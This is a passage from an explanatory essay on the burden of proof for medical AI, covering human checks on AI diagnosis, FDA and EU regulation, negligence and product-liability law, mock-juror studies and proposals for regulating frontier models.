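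Epocrates reports that the American College of Physicians treats skill loss as an ethical issue because patients get hurt when a system fails and the doctor can no longer catch the error. The college wants AI to act alone only rarely, in simple, low-risk decisions. But a doctor who works beside an AI all day may lose her skills anyway. If skill loss is real, she also needs regular practice without the AI.

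### Finding out what a check adds

A hospital that already uses a check can measure its effect fairly easily, as long as it records the AI's original answers. Only the overruled answers matter, because the AI and the checker agree on all the others. Suppose a checker overrules the AI 50 times in 1,000 cases, and she is right 30 times and the AI 20 times. The check has then raised accuracy by one percentage point. A 30–20 split could easily be luck, but if she kept the same success rate over 2,000 cases and 100 overrulings, the hospital could be reasonably confident that she was helping. It should also count serious mistakes separately.

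A doctor who dismisses a suspected cancer may not order a biopsy, so it can take a long time to find out whether the doctor or the AI was right. The same delay occurs when a hospital runs an AI silently, without showing doctors its results.

Since the hospital has the records, it makes sense for it to produce this evidence, whichever side the evidence supports. Until that evidence exists, keeping the check is the better default for most medical AI, because most field trials tested the AI with a person involved. But if the records show that most overrulings are wrong, and that the correct ones don't prevent serious harm, the people who want to keep the check should have to explain why.

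### Checks on diagnosis and checks on treatment

Some defenders of a human role don't claim that doctors are more accurate. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman, a senior author of the Boston study, made the case for one in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they agree that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Patients often have other illnesses, or goals that differ from what the trials measured, so "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine".

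Someone then has to answer for that choice. Parsons and Rodman think a clinician who must answer for it and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

A case in Toro-Tobon's *Clinician in the loop* (2026) helps show the limits of this argument. A doctor scans a patient's thyroid and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as probably cancer. Whether it is cancer doesn't depend on the patient's goals or on who takes the blame, so if the AI is more accurate about such growths, nothing in Parsons and Rodman's argument favours the doctor's reading. But a frail 85-year-old might reasonably refuse a biopsy that a healthy 40-year-old would want, even if the AI is right about both.

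Diagnosis and treatment do overlap. A patient's circumstances can be evidence about the diagnosis, for instance if he has secretly stopped taking his pills. But a doctor who overrules the AI for that reason is claiming to be more accurate, and the hospital can test that claim. Deciding how suspicious a growth must look before the AI flags it also involves a value judgement, as it did for the pathologists who counted tumours in rats. People should make that judgement, but they can make it once for the whole clinic without rereading every scan.

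Accountability is a weak reason for checking each diagnosis. Parsons and Rodman say that clinicians really own a decision only if they still reason about it, and a doctor who approves hundreds of AI diagnoses a day can't reason much about each one. Toro-Tobon and colleagues complain that the check moves responsibility for the AI's safety from developers to doctors already short of time. A hospital or developer could answer for a wrong diagnosis instead, depending on how the law treats doctors who overrule an AI or follow it.

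Defenders of a human check on treatment shouldn't rely on accuracy either. In the Boston study, o1-preview did far better than doctors on the cases about managing patients. AI can also help doctors with such cases, though. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 doctors, half of them using GPT-4, worked on five cases of this kind. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points (range 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case.

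Parsons and Rodman can reply that a scoring sheet leaves out what the patient wants. That is a good reply, but it assumes that doctors find out what patients want and act on it. In simulated consultations that Medical Economics describes, physicians gave Google's AMIE favourable ratings for drawing out patients' complaints 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji wants trials in real care that measure patients' experience as well as their health. Researchers could use such a trial to ask patients whether their treatment suited their lives, and they might find that doctors do no better than AI.

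Even then, someone would have to answer to the patient for the choice. That is a good reason for a clinician to decide on the treatment with the patient, including when an AI has made the diagnosis without a human check.

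## Where law and regulators put the burden now

The law already splits the burden of proof. A company usually has to show a regulator that a medical AI is acceptably safe before selling it. If the AI then harms a patient, the patient usually has to prove that somebody was at fault. California's freeway ban puts a burden on both sides, since the state needed grounds to withdraw Waymo's permission and Waymo now needs evidence to get it back.

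### Clearance and approval in the United States

What the maker of a medical device must show depends mainly on the device's risk. A high-risk device needs full approval, which requires "an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness", according to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. A low- or moderate-risk device can get 510(k) clearance instead if a similar device, known as the predicate, is already legally on the market. If there is no predicate, the maker can instead seek De Novo classification. The lowest-risk devices generally need no review before sale.

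For clearance, the maker has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010) defines two devices as equivalent if they have the same intended use and the same technology. If only the technology differs, the maker has to show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no new questions about safety or effectiveness.

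The FDA therefore compares a new program with another device, not with doctors. If doctors catch 85% of cases of a disease and a program already on sale catches 80%, the FDA could clear a new program that catches 81%. Clearance is not evidence that an AI outperforms experts, and an AI that does outperform them still needs a predicate or one of the other routes.

Clearance is still a serious review. The average application is over 1,000 pages long, and in a typical year fewer than 2% of cleared devices are subject to either of the two more serious classes of recall. But a low recall rate shows only that few devices turn out to be dangerous or faulty. ImageChecker, the mammography software that didn't help radiologists find more cancers, worked as its maker intended, so there was no reason to recall it. It had also gone through full approval, so the stricter process doesn't guarantee a useful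 product either.

The FDA can make the burden heavier as evidence comes in. Since 1976 it has stopped makers from using 1,758 devices as predicates, 84% of them since 2012. It can also move a type of device into the high-risk class and require full approval. In this respect, American device law already comes close to varying the burden with the stakes and the evidence.

The FDA hasn't decided how to treat generative AI devices. In August, it asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026), it is considering whether to make some of them show competence in their intended clinical tasks. This would at least compare an AI with what we expect of clinicians instead of with an older device. But a written exam would be a poor test, because models in Bean's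 study did well on exam questions about conditions that most of their users failed to identify.

Doctors and device makers want different things from the FDA. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want responsibility for safety and performance to fall on technology companies, which they consider best equipped to evaluate their own tools. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current methods and avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

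AdvaMed's request is reasonable for a tool that can do little harm. For riskier tools, good monitoring justifies a lower standard of proof before sale, so makers who resist monitoring weaken their own case for quick clearance. The FDA oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, so a general chatbot that people ask about their headaches may never face any of these requirements.

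### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts most of its duties on the makers of "high-risk" ones. A medical AI is high-risk if EU device law already requires an outside body to assess it, which is true of most diagnostic tools. Such devices will have to meet both the AI Act and device law. This was in some doubt until a political agreement in May 2026 settled it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

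*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes the main duties. The maker must document the system's overall logic, algorithms and key design decisions. The instructions must state the system's expected accuracy, how the maker tested it, and what could affect it. A hospital that uses the system must monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These are mostly duties to produce information, which fits the argument that the burden belongs with whoever has the data. The older device rules, which already apply, cover the clinical evidence.

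The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls this a significant postponement from the general application date of 2 August 2026.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. If a maker follows the EU's official standards, regulators must presume its system complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

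Without standards, a company can have the burden of proof and no clear idea of how to meet it. Developers of general-purpose models would be in much the same position if they had to prove their models safe, as Children of Icarus proposes. Enforcing the rules anyway might have kept useful systems off the market. The EU instead postponed the burden, which leaves patients with less protection in the meantime than the Act promised them. The EU was never committed to making every business prove safety first, since the Commission rejected that general reading of the precautionary principle in 2000.

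### Therapy bans and Utah's trial

Some American states prohibit certain uses of AI outright. Reason reports that Nevada doesn't let an AI provide mental health care or imply that it can. Illinois doesn't let AI provide therapy, and human therapists there may not use it to "detect emotions or mental states". In August 2026, Ohio, California, Minnesota and Kentucky were considering similar laws.

A company can't meet the burden of proof under a ban like this, because no amount of evidence would get it permission. If a trial found that patients recovered faster with an AI than with a human therapist, the company would still have to persuade the legislature to change the law. Caution is reasonable in therapy because some patients are suicidal, and a company may never find out what happened to someone who stopped replying. But many people who would use an AI therapist have no human one, so the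 ban could also do serious harm. An exception for supervised trials would keep most of the protection and let the state find out how well AI therapy works.

In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with the startup Doctronic that allows the company's AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI handles that class alone.

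If the doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 1.2% (3/250). The review would catch a common fault but could easily miss a rare and dangerous one, such as a failure to notice that a patient's kidneys have got worse. Utah would need to keep checking a sample of renewals after the first 250 to find faults like that.

Renewing a prescription is a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. A delay can also harm a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills. These arguments don't apply to a first conversation with a suicidal teenager, so a state could consistently adopt both Illinois's and Utah's approaches.

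### What a patient has to prove

In a negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the defendant didn't take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The usual standard of proof is "more likely than not". Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory*, an earlier version of Berz's argument, describes two claims a patient might bring when a doctor misses a cancer. One is that the doctor should have used an AI that would have spotted it. The other is that the doctor used one and should not have overruled it.

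The best-known American precedent for the first kind of claim is a 1932 tugboat case. In March 1928 the T.J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains had missed the weather forecast. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, so the owner could say it had followed normal practice. Judge Learned Hand ruled that this was no excuse, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

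When Hand faulted the tug owners for lacking working radios, he had evidence of how radios performed in the field. They were cheap and reasonably reliable, and the captains of other tugs who had received the forecast had taken shelter that day. A superior test score for an AI is not enough to put a hospital without it in the same position as the tug owners. The Swedish mammography trial provides evidence similar to Hand's for screening, while the Boston study provides much less for triage.

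In another barge case, in 1947, Hand wrote down a formula that American courts often use. Someone is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution (Hand called it the "burden", but it has nothing to do with the burden of proof), *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is how bad the harm would be. Suppose it costs $10 per patient to use an AI at triage, including staff time, and a serious missed diagnosis costs $500,000. If the AI would prevent one of these in every 10,000 patients, *P* × *L* is $50 and the hospital is negligent not to use it. If it would prevent one in every 100,000, *P* × *L* is $5 and the hospital isn't. The patient would have to show which figure is closer to the truth, and nobody has measured it for o1.

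The tugboat case is also harder to use against doctors, because American courts have traditionally let the medical profession set its own standard of care. A famous exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington state's highest court held two eye doctors liable for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. The test was simple, cheap and harmless, which would be harder to say of an AI that raises many false alarms.

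English law also starts from what doctors normally do. The claimant in *Bolam* (1957) was injured during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors hadn't given him a relaxant drug or held him down. Medical opinion was divided about both precautions, and he lost. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. In *Bolitho* (1997), a case about a child who died after doctors didn't intubate him, the House of Lords held that this opinion must also have a logical basis, though the claim still failed.

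A doctor who ignores a superior AI can currently rely on *Bolam*, because plenty of responsible doctors don't use one. Under *Bolitho*, the patient can reply that those doctors have no good reason not to. Courts have accepted this kind of argument before, as in *Marriott* (1999), where a small chance of very serious harm made it indefensible not to refer a patient for tests. The burden of proof is still on the patient, but the patient's case becomes stronger as evidence from trials accumulates.

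### Whether a better machine creates a duty to use it

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted that malpractice law would eventually require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis, once the machines were demonstrably better than people. They feared that hospitals would then stop employing human diagnosticians, leaving few independent human judgements for checking the machines or training new ones. They wanted to change the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

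Berz, a law lecturer at Oxford, argues that statistical superiority alone doesn't create such a duty in England. Her argument has roughly four steps:

- A doctor can't have a duty to use a device that it would be unlawful to use, so the AI needs regulatory approval first.
- Even with approval, a doctor may not know how often the AI fails on patients like hers, because the maker tested it on other people.
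- An AI that beats the average doctor may not beat this particular doctor.
- A better average can conceal worse results for a minority, and the law protects individual patients.

Installing an AI also takes money and work. Berz notes that the National Health Service lists 29 steps for adopting one, 20 of them legally required.

The point about the particular doctor has some force, because the AI was no better than about one in five of the radiologists in Agarwal's study. But as Berz explains, English negligence law measures everyone against a reasonably competent professional, so a doctor can't defend a mistake by saying that he isn't very good. If the AI beats the average doctor, it probably beats a weak one by even more, so for a weak doctor this step counts against Berz's conclusion.

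She thinks a duty to use an AI tool could eventually arise, once it has regulatory approval, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its data and limits. A doctor who then didn't use it would have to explain why, for example that the patient refused or had a condition the tool wasn't designed for. "Mere unease" wouldn't be enough. This is much like the staged approach after a successful trial.

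Berz adds that doctors should have a duty to follow a particular output only if they can understand, in clinical terms, why the AI produced it. This seems too strict. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients get better. Berz replies that drugs have to meet clear standards of safety and efficacy and that AI currently doesn't. That is a good reason to require trials of AI, but a convincing trial would remove much of the need to explain every output.

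Her article also leaves out generative models, so it doesn't directly cover systems like o1. Her concern about inconsistent outputs would apply to them too, since the models in Bean's study gave conflicting advice about a brain haemorrhage.

A doctor who follows an AI is safer from liability if NICE has endorsed the tool, but this is not always a complete defence. Berz gives the example of a doctor who stops investigating because an AI wrongly reports that there is no brain tumour. She could still be liable if she used the tool outside its intended scope or ignored other signs of a tumour.

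### Proving that the AI would have helped

A patient who shows that the doctor should have used an AI still has to prove causation, meaning a more than 50% chance that the AI would have caught what the doctor missed. Average scores don't establish this. At triage in Boston, the better physician failed on 34 of the 76 patients and o1 succeeded on 51. Depending on how their mistakes overlapped, o1 could have succeeded on anywhere from nine of those 34 patients (26%) to all of them.

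It may be more direct for an expert witness to give the same version of the model the hospital record as it stood at the time, ideally many times, and see what it outputs. Nobody can do that with a human colleague who might have been on duty that night. But the hospital has to have kept that record, and the developer has to keep old versions available.

Courts can help a claimant when evidence is missing because of the defendant's fault. Berz cites *Keefe*, in which an employer hadn't taken compulsory noise measurements. The court therefore judged the worker's evidence generously and the employer's sceptically, without formally moving the burden of proof. Berz thinks the same could apply to a hospital that doesn't keep an AI's outputs or record how its doctors used them.

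This gives the hospital a reason to keep records, but English consent rules may discourage it from testing the AI. According to Berz, a doctor probably has to tell a patient if the AI is known to do worse for people in the patient's group, but may not have to if nobody has tested it on that group. A hospital could then avoid the disclosure by not testing, which is the incentive Arcuri warned about.

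### The new EU product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But a court has to presume a defect in any of these situations:

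- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has presented a plausible case and the court has ordered disclosure.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes.
- Technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that the product is likely to be defective.

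The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption in each case. There are similar presumptions about causation.

Complexity alone does not trigger the presumption in the last of these rules, because the claimant also has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Htin's summary in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* treats complexity as enough. American civil courts normally require only that a claim be likely, but judges in many European countries have to be much surer than that, so the rule mainly lowers the standard of proof there.

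An AI that misses a tumour isn't necessarily defective. Google's eye-screening system missed some cases of sight-threatening disease in Thailand, though fewer than specialists did. A miss may harm the patient, but a single miss by a system with that record isn't an obvious malfunction like an exploding bottle. The patient would have a better case if the manufacturer had hidden a higher error rate for people like them, which the disclosure rule could reveal.

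The delay to the AI Act weakens the rule about mandatory safety requirements. The Act's high-risk duties won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, so until then a patient can't use a breach of them to establish that a device was defective. A breach of the older device rules would still count. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. Some of the cancers that Swedish radiologists missed took up to two years to appear, and by then a hospital could lawfully have deleted the logs unless another rule required it to keep them.

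The U.S. has no equivalent federal law. Htin proposes that American courts presume a developer negligent when its AI causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This would help patients, who can't inspect the system themselves. But a company can follow every step of a risk-management process and still sell something that doesn't work, so developers should probably also have to produce results from ordinary use.

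### What mock jurors decided

American juries usually decide whether a doctor was negligent, and an experiment suggests that they treat a doctor's disagreement with an AI as a sign of fault. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed in a patient who suffered irreversible damage or lung cancer in a patient who died.

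Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that the researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the facts. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, gives the exact figures for the versions in which the AI had flagged the problem. The results for the brain bleed were:

| What the participants learned | Sided with the patient |
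|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants saw how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the tumour, again more than when the AI had missed it. They were less likely to blame the radiologist for disagreeing with the AI if they knew its error rate.

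If the participants were evenly divided, each version had at most about 260 readers per case. The difference between 50% and 56% could easily be chance, but the increase to 72.9% is unlikely to be. The participants judged hypothetical cases, though, while a real jury would hear expert witnesses for both sides and discuss the case before deciding.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. It is fair to hold her more responsible if she dismissed a warning, but how much more depends on how good the warnings are. In the screening clinic imagined earlier, more than 90% of the AI's alarms were false, so a radiologist there has to dismiss most of them to do her job properly. If she fears a lawsuit each time, she may order more tests for everyone the AI flags, and then her check no longer protects anyone from false alarms. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine.

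The error rate can be the radiologist's best defence, but she may have to get it from the developer or the hospital. This is another reason to make both produce their data, which would protect doctors as well as patients.

A follow-up study found that blame also depends on how the radiologist works. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, while 53% blamed one who looked twice. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says the researchers reused the hypothetical case from their earlier work. Both radiologists missed the bleed, so the second look did not help the patient. A hospital that requires two looks to avoid lawsuits could lose much of the time the AI was meant to save.

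### Who should pay instead of the doctor

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI they used as intended injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance. Hospitals, insurers and other organisations would be responsible for harm from an AI that they required doctors to use.

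The AMA has a good argument when the doctor had no real choice. Bettelheim describes the AMA's example, an AI that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to check. Doctors also seem to get more than their share of the blame. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system or the regulator. Htin calls the person in this position a "liability sponge".

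But shielding doctors from liability protects patients only if somebody else has to pay. In an Alabama case about a patient who died after screening for heart abnormalities, the software's developer avoided liability because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors. If a law had protected the doctors too, the family might have had nobody to sue. So any such law should probably also stop developers from escaping liability through their contracts.

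The AMA's request is also hard to reconcile with its view that doctors have to be in the loop. If accountability makes clinicians more careful, as Parsons and Rodman argue, a doctor who doesn't have to answer for harm from an AI has less reason to check it. Protecting doctors from liability is easier to justify for a diagnosis that the hospital has delegated to the AI than for a treatment that the doctor chose with the patient.

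### Proposals for the most powerful models

Suing a company after the harm is a poor safeguard against catastrophe, because the damage could far exceed what the company could pay. This is an argument for making developers of the most powerful general-purpose models prove something before release, but there is no agreement in the U.S. about what they should have to prove.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That puts the burden of persuasion on the government and sets a high standard, since a model could be very dangerous even if no one could show that the danger was imminent. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

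In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a plan that would require more of developers. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation for their own benefit.

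Mandatory testing gives developers the burden of production, but it doesn't by itself determine who loses if the results are inconclusive. Under the standard in the leaked bill, the developer could release the model, while under a rule like the one for new drugs, it would have to wait. Mandatory testing would still help a government that has to persuade a court, because the government would otherwise depend on whatever evidence the developer chose to share.
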